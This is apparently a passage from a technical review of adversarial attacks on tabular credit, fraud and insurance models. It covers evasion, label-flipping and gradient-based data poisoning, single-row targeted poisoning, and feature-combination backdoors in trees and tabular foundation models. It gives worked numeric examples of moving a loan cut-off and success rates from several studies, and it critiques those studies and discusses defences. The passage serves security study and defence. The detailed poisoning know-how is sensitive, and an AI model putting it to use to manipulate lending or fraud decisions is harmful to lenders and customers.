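For card fraud, Lunghi and colleagues reject the requirement that an altered payment stay close to an original. Investigators have time to check only the few most suspicious payments, so they will probably never see one that the model passes. A thief with a stolen card also chooses the amount and the shop freely, so there is no honest original to compare the payment with.

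Kireev and colleagues object to limiting attacks on tabular data to imperceptible changes. It is unclear whether changing a payment from $200 to $201 is perceptible. A thief who gets $2,000 past the model instead of $200 makes more money, but the change is large and obvious, so a test limited to small changes would miss it.

The disagreement depends largely on who reads the rows that a model accepts. At BGL BNP Paribas, experts re-examine only the overdrafts that the model rejects. The six transactions that got through Cartella and colleagues' commercial system also skipped the human check. In both systems, an attacker who gets past the model faces no further check. That is not true at a lender whose staff read every application or review cases close to the threshold. An attack that makes the smallest possible change leaves its row just past the threshold, where a review of close cases would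 catch it.

Kireev and colleagues suggest treating the risk of discovery as another deduction from the attacker's gain. If a fraud is worth $500 and inspectors look at 2% of accepted cases and always notice the alteration, the expected loss is $10, which a thief may well accept. If they look at every case, the expected loss is the full $500. The value of a less noticeable change is the expected loss it avoids, but calculating this requires knowing how often inspectors notice a given change. Cartella and colleagues assumed which fields inspectors check, and neither group showed altered rows to inspectors.

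## Poisoning experiments: how corrupted training data moves a model

The damage from poisoned training data lasts until the firm retrains the model on clean data. The attacker may want the model to do worse overall, to give a chosen answer in one case, or to contain a backdoor, which makes it respond to a planted pattern called the trigger. Grosse, Demontis and colleagues also sort attacks by aim in *Machine Learning Security Against Data Poisoning*. The aim affects what the firm can notice. General damage lowers accuracy on ordinary test rows, so routine monitoring may catch it. One wrong answer among thousands hardly changes accuracy, and a backdoor has little effect on it until somebody submits the trigger.

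Whatever the aim, the attacker can flip labels (the recorded outcomes), alter features or add rows. Researchers often study label flipping because wrong labels are common even without an attack, especially in data collected from outside sources.

### One split and several ways to move it

In an invented loan file, ten past borrowers have card use of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.0. The five above 0.5 defaulted and the others repaid. A decision tree with one split puts its cut-off where it makes the fewest errors, between 0.5 and 0.6, and most programs choose the midpoint, 0.55. A new applicant with card use of 0.65 is above the cut-off, so the lender refuses the loan.

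An attacker now relabels the borrowers at 0.6 and 0.7 as having repaid. The old cut-off would make two errors on the altered file, while any cut-off between 0.7 and 0.8 would make none. Training therefore moves the cut-off to 0.75, and the applicant at 0.65 gets the loan. The new tree fits the altered data perfectly, so its training error does not reveal the attack.

An attacker who can only add rows could insert two fake borrowers with card use of 0.65, labelled as having repaid. The old cut-off then makes two errors, while a cut-off between 0.65 and 0.7 makes only one, on the real defaulter at 0.6. An attacker who can only alter features could change the recorded card use of the defaulters at 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 to 0.9. This leaves a gap between 0.5 and 0.9, so the cut-off moves to the midpoint, 0.70. The applicant gets the loan in both cases.

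Which rows the attacker changes matters as much as how many. If the attacker relabels the borrowers at 0.9 and 1.0 instead, the cut-off stays at 0.55, because three of the five borrowers above it are still labelled as defaults.

A backdoor needs another feature to carry the trigger. Suppose the file also records the purpose of each loan, and the attacker adds two borrowers with card use of 0.9 and a rare loan purpose, both labelled "repaid". If the tree is allowed a second split, it can separate borrowers with that purpose from other high-use borrowers and put them in a leaf labelled "repaid". Applicants with other purposes get the same predictions as before.

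### Choosing poison rows for a logistic regression

The weights of a logistic regression shift smoothly when a training row moves, so an attacker can use a gradient to decide where to put a poison row. The complication is that the damage depends on the weights after the firm has refitted the model. Demontis and colleagues therefore write the attack as an optimisation on two levels:

- attacker: choose the row x_c to maximise L(clean rows, w*)
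- learner: w* is the set of weights w that minimises T(training rows plus x_c, w)

L is the model's loss on clean rows that the attacker has set aside to measure the damage. T is the ordinary training loss plus a penalty on large weights. The attacker fixes the label of x_c in advance, usually to the wrong class.

The attacker needs to know how L changes as x_c moves. The poison row is not among the clean rows, so it affects L only through the weights. When training finishes, the slope of T with respect to the weights is zero. If x_c then moves slightly, the weights must shift by just enough to bring the slope back to zero, and this condition gives the shift without retraining:

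gradient of L with respect to x_c = −(∂²T/∂x_c∂w) · (∂²T/∂w²)⁻¹ · (∂L/∂w)

The first factor measures how much changing the row changes its training-loss gradient with respect to the weights. The middle factor, the inverse of the training loss's curvature, determines how far the weights move in response to a given change in that gradient. The last factor measures how much a change in the weights affects the clean loss.

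In a hypothetical model with a single weight, moving the poison row by one unit adds 2 to the slope of T. The curvature of T is 20, so the weight shifts by −2/20 = −0.1. If the clean loss falls by 3 for each unit increase in the weight, this shift raises it by 0.3. A stronger penalty on large weights that doubled the curvature to 40 would halve that increase, other things being equal.

In logistic regression, a training row's contribution to the gradient is proportional to one minus the probability that the model gives its recorded label. Rows the model already fits well therefore contribute almost nothing, whereas a row whose label contradicts the model contributes close to the maximum that the size of its features allows. Because of that limit, a single row with plausible values has only a limited effect on a model trained on a large file.

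The attack computes the gradient, moves the poison row a step, returns it to the permitted range if necessary, retrains and repeats until the damage stops growing. Demontis and colleagues tested it on models that tell handwritten 8s from 9s, with 500 clean training images and up to 125 poisoned ones. The attack did more damage to models with a weak penalty than to models of the same type with a strong one. On photographs of faces, the difference for logistic regression could have been due to chance (p = 0.10).

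Surrogate models also worked for poisoning. The best surrogates were usually about as complex as the target, whereas simpler ones tended to be better for evasion. Some poison rows prepared on a surrogate did more damage than those from the full-knowledge attack. This can happen when gradient steps get stuck at a poor solution that a smoother surrogate helps avoid. Demontis and colleagues had no gradient attack for random forests, so they used the forests only as targets for attacks prepared on other models.

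Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating Machine Learning*, used optimisation to poison linear regression models, which predict a number instead of a class, on data from health care, loan assessment and real estate. They also built a faster attack that needs only limited knowledge of the training process. Their defence, TRIM, repeatedly fits the model to the rows with the smallest errors and leaves out the rest, and they proved an upper bound on the damage that remains. They later reported in a note to the paper that a programming error had made TRIM look better than it was, but the corrected version still clearly beat earlier defences. Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger (2020), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses*, introduced an attack that needs no knowledge of the model and tested a new defence on 26 datasets.

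Trimming works only if the model fits poisoned rows badly. The one-split tree above fits the two relabelled borrowers perfectly, so a defence that removes rows with large errors after training would keep them.

Other defences remove unusual rows before training. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* gives approximate upper bounds on the loss that any attack in a broad family can cause after this filtering. The bounds assume that the dataset is large and that genuine outliers have little effect on the model. Fraud data may break the second assumption, because real frauds are often the outliers. Attackers can also design rows to pass the filter. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) evaded several common types of filter this way, and adding 3% poisoned data raised a spam classifier's error from 3% to 24%.

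### Random errors in the labels

The simplest poisoning attack relabels rows at random. Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, tested it on 8,000 training images of handwritten digits. With 20% of the labels wrong, logistic regression's accuracy on clean images fell from 90.1% to 83.0%, while a random forest's fell only from 94.8% to 94.0%. On pictures of clothing, logistic regression lost 5.0 percentage points and the random forest lost 0.2. In each tree of a forest, a wrong label affects only the inputs that share its leaf. The leaves differ from tree to tree, so the other trees usually outvote the error.

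These results come from images, and the loss for logistic regression probably overstates the risk to a credit model. With 784 pixels and ten classes, the model fits 7,850 weights and constants to 8,000 images, so it can match many of the wrong labels. A scorecard with 28 numerical features fits 28 weights and one constant, often to hundreds of thousands of loans.

Random label flips can still harm a lender that uses a fixed threshold. If a fifth of labels are flipped, a borrower with a true default probability of p is labelled a defaulter with probability 0.2 + 0.6p. The ranking of borrowers stays the same, so a well-fitted model keeps roughly the same AUC, but its predicted probabilities move towards one half. A lender that refuses anyone with a predicted probability above 0.30 then refuses everyone with a true probability above about 0.17.

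A borrower would prefer flips in one direction. If the attacker relabels a random fifth of the defaulters as having repaid, p becomes 0.8p, and the same lender approves people with true probabilities up to 0.375. AUC would again give little warning, but comparing predicted default rates with those observed later would reveal the problem, provided the attacker cannot also alter the new outcomes.

### Changing the answer for one applicant

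Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, ask how few training labels an attacker must change to make a model give a chosen prediction for one case. Their attacker knows the model is linear but not how the firm trains it.

They prove that this problem is NP-complete, so no efficient method solves every instance unless P equals NP. The proof starts from the vertex cover problem, which asks for the fewest points in a network such that every link touches at least one of them. They create a training row for each point and each link, arranged so that the minimum number of labels to change equals the minimum number of points. For a triangle, which needs two points, the attacker must change two labels. Like the hardness proof for tree ensembles, this result describes only the worst case.

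Gupta and colleagues compute upper and lower bounds on the smallest number of training labels that must be changed to give a target case the wanted label. For the upper bound, they add enough copies of the target case, with the wanted label, to outnumber the training rows. They then train a linear classifier on the result and count the original rows it misclassifies. Relabelling those rows makes the whole file agree with a classifier that gives the wanted answer. For the lower bound, they divide the file into small parts, use a mixed-integer program to find the fewest label changes needed in each part, and add up the results.

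The table compares their averages with those of a method by Yang, Xu and Yu, which also searches for a small set of labels but uses knowledge of the model and its loss function.

| Data | Training rows | Lower bound | Upper bound | Upper bound as share of rows | Yang and colleagues: labels | Cases where their method found an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (4 or 0) | 1,404 | 0.03 | 11 | 0.8% | 227 | 8% |
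| Census income | 80,136 | 87 | 2,542 | 3.2% | 7,013 | 19% |
| Loans | 11,200 | 111 | 3,548 | 31.7% | 42 | 60% |

The upper bound of 3,548 labels makes the loan model look very hard to poison, but an attacker may need far fewer. Gupta and colleagues require a linear classifier that fits every row of the poisoned file, whereas an ordinary logistic regression tolerates errors. If the best linear model gets 2,000 loans wrong before any attack, the number of labels to change starts at about 2,000, even for an applicant who already gets the wanted answer. This matters little for the digits, which a linear model separates almost perfectly, but loan outcomes are much noisier. The lower bound uses the same definition, so it doesn't guarantee that 110 wrong labels are harmless to a model that tolerates errors.

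Yang and colleagues' method found an average of 42 labels to change, or 0.4% of the file. That is closer to what a well-informed attacker might need, but the average covers only the 60% of cases where the method found an answer. The method is also unreliable. When Gupta and colleagues retrained linear models on the relabelled loans, the target got the wanted answer 46% of the time with that method's labels and 93% of the time with their own, much larger sets.

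They also suggest that a refused applicant could contest the decision by asking for the smallest set of past labels on which it depends and challenging any that are wrong.

A certified defence by Levine and Feizi limits what any small set of poisoned rows can do. The firm divides its training data into, say, 100 parts, trains a model on each and takes a majority vote. A row's content determines which part it goes to, so an added row affects only one model. If 70 models vote to refuse an applicant and 30 to approve, 19 added rows cannot produce a majority for approval, whatever they contain. The drawback is that each model has little data. The public card-payment file has about 490 frauds, so each of the 100 models would get about five.

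A single corrupted training row can reverse an undefended model's prediction. In *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models*, Alparslan (2026) replaced a random training row with an exact copy of the target row, but with the wrong label. Across 30 datasets with at most 2,400 training rows each, this reversed 98.7% of a random forest's correct predictions, 52% of those made by CatBoost, a boosting program, and 1.8% of logistic regression's. Copies with the correct label reversed none.

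The forest that withstood random flips is thus the easiest of these models to poison for a chosen case. This is because, under the default settings, each tree trains on a random draw of rows with repeats, which includes any given row about 63% of the time, and grows until every leaf holds only one class. In a tree that includes the false copy, the target row always lands in the same leaf as the copy and gets the wrong label. About 63 of the 100 trees therefore vote for the wrong answer, enough for a majority. A single copy failed only when the training data also contained a genuine duplicate of the target row with the correct label. Requiring each leaf to hold at least 50 borrowers, for example, would greatly weaken this attack.

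The weights of a logistic regression depend on all the rows together, and one false copy changed the predicted probability by a median of only 0.003. But logistic regression was also the least accurate model when there was no attack.

### Backdoors in tabular models

In image research, a backdoor trigger can be a small white square in the corner of a picture. When Khan and Abusaqer added such a square to 5% of their training images, at least 96.7% of test images with the square got the attacker's label, and accuracy on ordinary images hardly changed. An insurance form has no unused space for such a mark, so the trigger has to be a combination of values that a real customer could have.

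Kühlem, Otten and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor attacks on DNN and GBDT*, tested combinations of feature values as backdoor triggers in boosted trees and neural networks trained on two insurance datasets. One set of models, trained on 11,123 rows, predicted the size of health-insurance claims. In one test, the trigger was a customer who had heart disease, worked as an accountant and lived in York. Adding a single false row with this trigger and a low claim halved the prediction for a customer identical to the one in that row. A few more rows lowered the predictions for other customers with the same trigger, and the models' overall error did not noticeably change.

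The attack mostly failed on models that detect fraudulent vehicle claims. The attacker usually needed at least 200 identical false rows, in a training set of 12,335, to get even a copy of the false claim past the model. When Kühlem and colleagues kept the trigger but varied the other features, two of their three triggers failed completely with 1,000 added rows. The third did somewhat better against the neural network. It included a make of car that appeared only three times in the training data, so few genuine rows contradicted the false ones.

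The fraud models' settings probably explain much of their resistance. In the boosted trees, every leaf had to hold at least 170 training rows, so a smaller group of false claims could not form its own leaf. Training also gave each fraud about 60 times the weight of a genuine claim, so rows labelled "genuine" had little influence. When Kühlem and colleagues lowered the minimum to 20 rows per leaf and allowed more and larger trees, the model became far easier to attack.

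The strong weighting also produces many false alarms. The boosted model caught 95.7% of frauds in the test set but flagged 47% of all claims, and 88% of those flags were false. An insurer that wanted fewer alarms might choose settings that make the model less resistant to a backdoor.

Ordinary data preparation can also defeat these attacks. Removing duplicates reduces identical false rows to a single copy, although one was enough to do harm in the health-insurance models. Dropping rare categories before training removes any trigger that depends on one. The attacker must also find customers who fit the trigger, because a false age or address could void the contract. Kühlem and colleagues consider getting rows into the training data the biggest obstacle, though they suggest that a dishonest broker or a single branch might manage it.

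An attacker can sometimes plant a backdoor without falsifying any labels. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (Nassiri, Challa and colleagues, 2026) describes work by Pleiter and colleagues, who planted strong backdoors in XGBoost and in transformers for tabular data. In one version, they added the trigger only to rows that already had the label the attacker wanted. Checking for wrong labels wouldn't reveal this attack, so the firm would have to look for the unusual combination of features that makes up the trigger.

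### Poisoning the context of tabular foundation models

A tabular foundation model, such as TabPFN or TabICL, comes already trained, mostly on large numbers of artificial tables. To use one, a firm gives it a new case along with a set of past cases and their outcomes, called the context. The model then predicts the new case's outcome without further training. Anyone who can write to the table that supplies the context can therefore influence the next prediction.

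Alparslan used the same false copies on both TabICL and TabPFN. One copy reversed 53% of TabICL's correct predictions and 65% of TabPFN's, averaged over the 30 datasets, and three copies reversed 94% and 97%. The attacker needs to know the target row and have write access to the data table, but doesn't need to know or query the model. Three of the datasets concern finance. The results table gives success rates among the rows that each model classified correctly before the attack. There were between 25 and 47 such rows per model and dataset.

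| Data | False copies | TabICL | TabPFN | Random forest | CatBoost | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | 1 | 3% | 15% | 100% | 20% | 3% |
| Credit | 3 | 90% | 73% | 100% | 85% | 3% |
| Card payments | 1 | 55% | 63% | 100% | 100% | 4% |
| Card payments | 3 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 28% |
| Company bankruptcy | 1 | 65% | 70% | 100% | 71% | 3% |
| Company bankruptcy | 3 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 3% |

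A single contradictory copy had little effect on the foundation models on the credit data. Noise may be part of the reason, since the models' AUC there is only about 0.84 and one contradictory outcome should count for less when similar borrowers often have different outcomes. But noise can't fully explain the result, because one copy reversed 72% and 100% of predictions on another dataset where the models performed about equally well. Adding two more copies to the credit data removed most of the protection.

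At most five of the attacked rows in the card-payment data were frauds, so the success rates mainly describe genuine payments that the models came to flag as fraudulent, and they are little guide to what thieves could achieve. The sample was also tiny. Its context held about four real frauds, so adding three false ones nearly doubled the fraud class. This may be why the attack worked even on logistic regression, where its success rate reached 56% with five copies.

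TabPFN decides by a weighted vote over the outcomes in the context. Among the predictions that one false copy reversed, genuine rows with the wrong label for the target case had 11% of the weight on average before the attack. The copy received 31%, too little to change the outcome alone, but it also raised the weight of those genuine rows to 45%, which gave the wrong label a majority. In TabICL, the copy instead moves the model's internal representation of the target case towards the wrong class.

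Other predictions barely changed, with the average AUC on the remaining test rows moving by at most 0.001, so the firm has to check each prediction separately. Alparslan proposes searching the context for exact duplicates of every new case before the model classifies it. In the experiment, this search finds every false copy. It raises a false alarm for 2% of ordinary cases on average, and for almost none in the three financial datasets. It would miss a copy with one slightly altered feature.

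If the firm fixes the context once and reuses it, an attacker has to add a false row before it is fixed, just as they would have to before training an ordinary model. If the model takes its context from a live table, an employee who records loan outcomes could add a false row after submitting an application and delete it once the loan is approved. Alparslan therefore recommends restricting who can write to the table and logging the context used for each prediction.

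Backdoors also work through the context, as Nassiri and colleagues showed by testing TabPFN and TabICL on records of network traffic. With 10 poisoned rows in a context of 2,000, the models classified 96% to 100% of malicious records carrying the trigger as harmless. The main trigger set several features ten standard deviations above the mean, which a simple range check would catch. The attack never worked on XGBoost, but the researchers had trained it on clean data, so this doesn't show that XGBoost resists backdoors.

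Wrong labels without a trigger had a weaker effect. Nassiri and colleagues relabelled some of the malicious records in the context as harmless. At 20%, the highest poisoning rate they tried, TabPFN was still 98.9% accurate on one dataset, although TabICL fell to 88.2%. They also tested an attacker who can only choose which genuine rows go into the context. Filling up to a fifth of the context with the cases closest to the opposite class had no systematic effect on accuracy. Both datasets were easy, with accuracy above 99% before any attack. Credit data would be a harder test because its classes overlap much more.

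## Experiments that replace real rows with generated ones

The attacks described so far change some values in real rows or add a few rows to a large file. A generative model can instead rewrite every row in a dataset. Reddy and colleagues used one to attack logistic regressions and decision trees trained on bank churn, loan default, credit-card data and two network-security datasets. Almost all the models then scored near one half, about what guessing would give. But the generator used no information about the models it attacked, and it may just have blurred the data. Later studies tested generators aimed at a particular model and compared them with simpler attacks.

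### How a variational autoencoder rewrites a row

A variational autoencoder (VAE) consists of two neural networks trained together. The first, the encoder, summarises a row as a short list of numbers, the latent code. For each number it gives an average μ and a spread σ. The program then draws random noise ε and computes

z = μ + σε

The second network, the decoder, turns z back into a full row.

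In an invented example, each applicant has two features, income and debt ratio, measured in standard deviations from the average, and the code z is a single number. The encoder computes μ = 0.5 × income − 0.5 × debt ratio and always gives σ = 0.3. The decoder returns an income of z and a debt ratio of −z. An applicant with an income of 1.0 and a debt ratio of −0.2 has μ = 0.6. If the noise is 0.5, z is 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.75, so the rebuilt row has an income of 0.75 and a debt ratio of −0.75.

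A second applicant, with an income of 0.2 and a debt ratio of −1.0, also has μ = 0.6, so the two are indistinguishable after encoding. Using the original data, a lender that approves anyone with an income above 0.5 would have approved the first and refused the second.

Training minimises the sum of two terms. The first is the difference between the rebuilt row and the original. The second is a penalty that keeps the codes close to a standard normal distribution, so that similar codes produce similar rows. For a code of one number, the penalty is

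½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

which is 0.93 for both applicants. It reaches zero only if μ = 0 and σ = 1 for everybody. The code then says nothing about the applicant, and the decoder can do no better than return an average row.

How well a VAE preserves its data therefore depends on the balance between the two terms. For a feature spread evenly between 0 and 1, always returning the average gives a mean squared error of only 0.083. Summed over 11 such features, this error is still less than the penalty of 0.93. Reddy and colleagues scale their features to between 0 and 1, and their formula gives the penalty its full weight. *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (He, Stevens and colleagues, 2025) instead multiplies the penalty by between 0.0001 and 0.01, depending on the dataset. Reddy and colleagues also use codes of at most eight numbers for rows with 12 to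 88 features, and they do not report how closely the rebuilt rows match the originals.

### Four generators and their effect on the models

Reddy and colleagues compare four versions of the VAE. The first uses ordinary neural networks, and the second, VAE-Deep-WNN, uses wavelet networks. Each unit in a wavelet network shifts and rescales its input, then applies a wave-shaped function such as cos(1.75x) · e^(−x²/2).

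The other two versions are "chaotic" copies of the first two that replace the random noise with numbers from the logistic map, which computes each number from the previous one as 4x(1 − x). Starting from 0.2, the next three numbers are 0.64, 0.92 and 0.29. These numbers always lie between 0 and 1, whereas normal noise is negative half the time, so the chaotic versions shift every code in the same direction, by half of σ on average.

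Each experiment uses 70% of the data for training and 30% for testing. In the evasion test, the generator learns from the training rows and then rewrites the whole test set, while the model stays unchanged. In the poisoning test, the generator rewrites the whole training set. A new model learns from the rewritten rows and then classifies the real test rows.

The table gives the study's "AUC" scores (the average of recall and specificity) for the three financial datasets. In each pair, the first figure is from the evasion test and the second from the poisoning test.

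| Data and model | Before | Ordinary VAE | Wavelet VAE | Chaotic ordinary VAE | Chaotic wavelet VAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Churn, logistic regression | 0.567 | 0.507, 0.502 | 0.498, 0.498 | 0.508, 0.521 | 0.505, 0.500 |
| Churn, decision tree | 0.674 | 0.602, 0.574 | 0.476, 0.513 | 0.553, 0.489 | 0.486, 0.454 |
| Loan default, logistic regression | 0.600 | 0.500, 0.563 | 0.505, 0.505 | 0.575, 0.575 | 0.502, 0.502 |
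| Loan default, decision tree | 0.665 | 0.493, 0.493 | 0.456, 0.456 | 0.569, 0.504 | 0.466, 0.493 |
| Card data, logistic regression | 0.880 | 0.545, 0.501 | 0.510, 0.510 | 0.517, 0.585 | 0.510, 0.534 |
| Card data, decision tree | 0.900 | 0.522, 0.492 | 0.501, 0.501 | 0.500, 0.521 | 0.501, 0.535 |

The scores of the network-security models, which were between 0.805 and 1.0 before the attack, also fell to between 0.48 and 0.52 with the wavelet version. Reddy and colleagues conclude that this version is the strongest attack and the chaotic ordinary version the weakest. On the churn and loan data, however, the logistic regressions' scores had little room to fall, since they were only 0.567 and 0.600 before the attack.

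### What a score near one half can mean

If the rewritten rows contain no information about the outcome, the model flags the same share r of frauds and of genuine payments. Its recall is then r and its specificity is 1 − r, so the average of the two is one half for any r. Random rows would therefore do as much damage as most of the generated ones did.

Reddy and colleagues think the large falls on the card and network data mean that the models now mistake one class for the other. A model that had swapped the classes would score far below one half. For instance, the decision tree for the card data would score 0.10 if it gave the opposite of its original answers.

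A score of 0.51 also does not show who gained. Nearly every fraud gets through if the score reflects recall of 2% and specificity of 100%. The same score could reflect recall of 100% and specificity of 2%, which would mean that the issuer catches every fraud but blocks almost all genuine payments, an outcome that does not help a thief. The study does not report recall and specificity separately, and it does not specify what prediction an attacker would want for any row.

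It also doesn't limit which features the generator may change or by how much, so an applicant's age can change as freely as the stated income. In the evasion test, the generator rewrites honest customers' rows too, although a thief controls only his or her own payments. In the poisoning test, the attacker replaces the entire training file. An attacker with that much access would not need a generator, because shuffling the outcomes would ruin the model just as thoroughly.

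The study assumes that the attacker has full knowledge of the model, but the attack does not use that knowledge. The generator's training formula has no term for the model's predictions, so training does not push rows towards a wrong prediction. Blurring alone can still cause errors in a decision tree. If many customers have an account balance of exactly zero, a tree may well split just above zero. A decoder that returns 0.01 instead of zero then sends all of those customers down the wrong branch.

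The search for good settings could have made this worse. Reddy and colleagues tried five wavelet functions and found that the choice strongly affected the attack's performance. They do not say whether they kept the settings that lowered the scores most, but doing so would have favoured generators that rebuild rows badly. Likewise, the "weakest" generator, which left the logistic regression for loan default at 0.575, may be the one that best preserved those rows.

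Chance could account for many of the differences between generators. The churn test set has 3,000 customers, and the study describes the data as balanced, which suggests that half of them left. If so, a model that guesses at random would score 0.5 on average, with a standard error of about 0.009. In the evasion test, all four of the logistic regression's churn scores are within one standard error of 0.5.

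This explanation fits the loan-default decision tree less well. Its score of 0.456 on 9,000 balanced rows is about eight standard errors below one half, so the rewritten rows probably still carried some information, which the tree used wrongly. However, the set of figures that includes this score has a separate problem.

### Duplicate figures and an unclear dataset

In the evasion test, a model trained on real rows classifies rewritten ones, while in the poisoning test, a model trained on rewritten rows classifies real ones. The two tests should almost never give the same score to three decimal places, but for the wavelet version they do in nine of the ten pairs of scores across the five datasets, including the 0.456 for loan default. The only exception is the churn tree. For the other three versions together, four of 30 pairs agree.

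Somebody most likely copied one column of results into the other table by mistake, so one set of results for the version that Reddy and colleagues call strongest is probably missing. Readers can't tell which test the figures come from. Some of the paper's conclusions also conflict with its figures. Reddy and colleagues write that the wavelet versions did more damage than the ordinary ones on every dataset and model, but in the evasion test on loan default, the ordinary version brought the logistic regression down to 0.500 and the wavelet version only to 0.505.

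It is also unclear whether the card data record defaults or fraud. The study lists them as "Credit-card Default", with 30,000 rows and 23 features, but its abstract and discussion of results refer to credit-card fraud. The study describes the file as highly imbalanced, and its models scored 0.88 and 0.90 before the attack, compared with 0.60 and 0.67 on a loan-default file that also has 30,000 rows. Both facts fit fraud better than default. The difference matters because a borrower filling in a form can alter different data from a thief making a payment.

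### The missing controls

Four comparisons would help to separate an attack from mere loss of information:

- **No noise.** Encode and decode each row with ε set to zero. If the score still falls to one half, the compression has destroyed the information and the noise is irrelevant.
- **Random changes of equal size.** Measure how far the generator moves each row, then move the row equally far in a random direction. A generated row is a better attack only if it does more damage.
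- **Shuffled columns.** Shuffle the values in each column among the rows. This keeps the distribution of every feature but breaks all links with the outcome, so it shows what complete loss of information looks like.
- **Rewritten rows for both training and testing.** If a model that learns from rewritten rows can classify other rewritten rows, the information has survived and only its form has changed.

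Niewzwaag and colleagues included a comparison with random changes when they ran salt-and-pepper noise beside gradient attacks on Lending Club loans.

He and colleagues measured how much a VAE damages data when it isn't used to attack a model. They trained classifiers on rows that had passed through the encoder and decoder, and compared them with classifiers trained on the original rows. Across six datasets, accuracy fell by 0.6 to 5.1 percentage points with a plain VAE, and by 0.3 to 4.2 points when they also trained the VAE's codes to predict the outcome. So passing data through a VAE need not ruin a model, but accuracy can hide a loss of recall. The German credit result calls for particular caution, because accuracy fell by just one point even though the better VAE reproduced only 74% of the categorical values correctly.

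Firms often add generated rows to training data on purpose. *Diffusion and Flow Matching Models for Tabular Data* (2025) describes FraudDDPM, which generates fraudulent and normal transactions with separate models and merges them with real data to give a fraud classifier a balanced training set. Reddy and colleagues also use SMOTE, which creates artificial rows of the rarer class, to help their models learn from imbalanced data. Generated rows can help or harm a model, depending on which properties of the real data they preserve.

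### Training a generator to fool a particular model

A generator becomes an attack in the usual sense when its training uses the target model's outputs. Dyrmishi, Stoian and colleagues (2024) converted four generators in this way in *Deep generative models as an adversarial attack strategy for tabular machine learning*. Three are generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network produces rows and another is trained to tell them from real ones. The fourth, TVAE, is a variational autoencoder (VAE) for tabular data. Each converted generator takes a real row and returns an altered one. Its training loss combines the generator's ordinary loss with a reward for misleading the target model and a penalty for large changes to the row.

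The experiments also tested a repair step that enforces feasibility rules. One of the datasets concerns whether customers repay their credit lines. In any possible row, the number of accounts insolvent for 60 days is at least the number insolvent for 90 days. If a generated row has one account at 60 days and three at 90, the repair step can keep the first value and lower the second to one. It goes through the features in a set order and changes each value only as much as the rules require.

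An attack counts as successful if the model gives the wrong answer and the row obeys the rules and stays within the budget. The table gives success rates on the credit-line data against three neural networks, as a share of all the original rows, including those the model got wrong without an attack. For the two generators, the second row of each pair gives the better of two results, one with repair during training and one with repair only at the end.

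| Attack | TorchRLN | VIME | TabTransformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the model's own error rate) | 28% | 26% | 28% |
| VAE | 18% | 16% | 17% |
| VAE with repair | 60% | 28% | 28% |
| WGAN (a type of GAN) | 31% | 34% | 33% |
| WGAN with repair | 93% | 77% | 95% |
| CPGD (gradient attack) | 27% | 31% | 27% |
| CAPGD (gradient attack) | 32% | 30% | 38% |
| MOEVA (genetic search) | 99% | 99% | 100% |

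The VAE without repair does worse than leaving the rows unchanged in all 12 combinations of dataset and model that Dyrmishi and colleagues tested. This can happen because an altered row that breaks a rule counts as a failure even if the model misclassifies it. If a VAE trained to mislead a model performs this poorly, one trained only to reproduce its data is unlikely to be a strong attack. But the models tested were neural networks, and logistic regression and trees may behave differently.

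WGAN with repair is a real attack. Before the attack, TabTransformer classified 72 of every 100 rows correctly and misclassified the other 28. The attack succeeded on 95 of every 100, so at least 67 rows went from right to wrong.

MOEVA, a genetic search, did better still, with the highest success rate, sometimes tied, in nine of the 12 combinations. It varies and selects altered rows over many rounds, much as Ghamizi and colleagues did with overdraft requests. The gradient attacks had little success against the credit-line models but beat every generator on medical records and phishing websites. A generator's main advantage is speed. WGAN trained on the credit-line data in about four minutes and then produced altered rows almost instantly, which would suit a lender that needs many of them for adversarial training.

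The maximum distance allowed in these experiments is unclear, because the text gives 0.05 and the caption of the results table gives 0.5. Readers can still compare the attacks if they all had the same limit, but cannot tell how large the changes were.

He and colleagues use a VAE differently. They encode a row, then search for a small shift δ in its code that makes the decoded row fool the target. The search minimises

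λ · max(score of the correct class − best score of any other class, 0) + ‖δ‖²

so it stops pushing once the model gives a wrong answer, and it otherwise keeps the shift small. They hope that the decoder will turn a small shift into a row that still resembles real data.

On German credit data, the attack succeeded against three models only 9% to 13% of the time, while PGD succeeded 88% to 95% of the time. He et al. attribute the attack's low success rate to having only 1,000 applicants, too few to train a good VAE. On census income data, with about 30,000 people, the attack succeeded 29% to 51% of the time and PGD 77% to 96%.

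They also count how many altered rows are outliers compared with the training data, and on the census data most of PGD's were. When only rows that were not outliers are counted, their attack succeeded 26% to 44% of the time and PGD 13% to 21%. On German credit, PGD still succeeded more often, at 33% to 70% against 9% to 13% for their attack.

The outlier test is biased towards the paper's own attack, because it measures distance in the VAE's latent space, where that attack already keeps its changes small. As printed, the test is also too lenient, because it compares a distance with a cut-off meant for squared distances. For German credit, this gives a limit of 15.5 instead of 3.9.

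A shift in the code usually changes several features at once, because no single number in the code corresponds to a single field on the form. On the census data, the attack altered an average of 4.7 of the 12 features. He and colleagues tried three ways to reduce this number, with little success. Changing this many features is a serious drawback for an attacker who can change only stated income or loan purpose.

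### Rows that break the rules and rows that lose information

Generators often produce impossible rows. Stoian, Dyrmishi and colleagues (*How Realistic Is Your Synthetic Data?*, 2024) tested five generators that create rows from scratch and counted the rows that broke at least one known rule.

| Generator | Lending Club loans (4 rules) | Credit lines (7 rules) | Medical records (31 rules) |
|---|---|---|---|
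| WGAN | 100% | 57.0% | 98.2% |
| TableGAN | 6.1% | 45.6% | 96.4% |
| CTGAN | 11.8% | 41.6% | 99.9% |
| TVAE | 3.9% | 55.5% | 99.9% |
| GOGGLE | 13.1% | 47.3% | 78.2% |

The number of rules partly explains the differences between datasets, since a row that must satisfy 31 rules has more chances to break one. The low rates for most generators on the loan data may only mean that the researchers had few rules to check. Reddy and colleagues describe no such check, so it is unknown how many of their rewritten rows a bank's system would have accepted.

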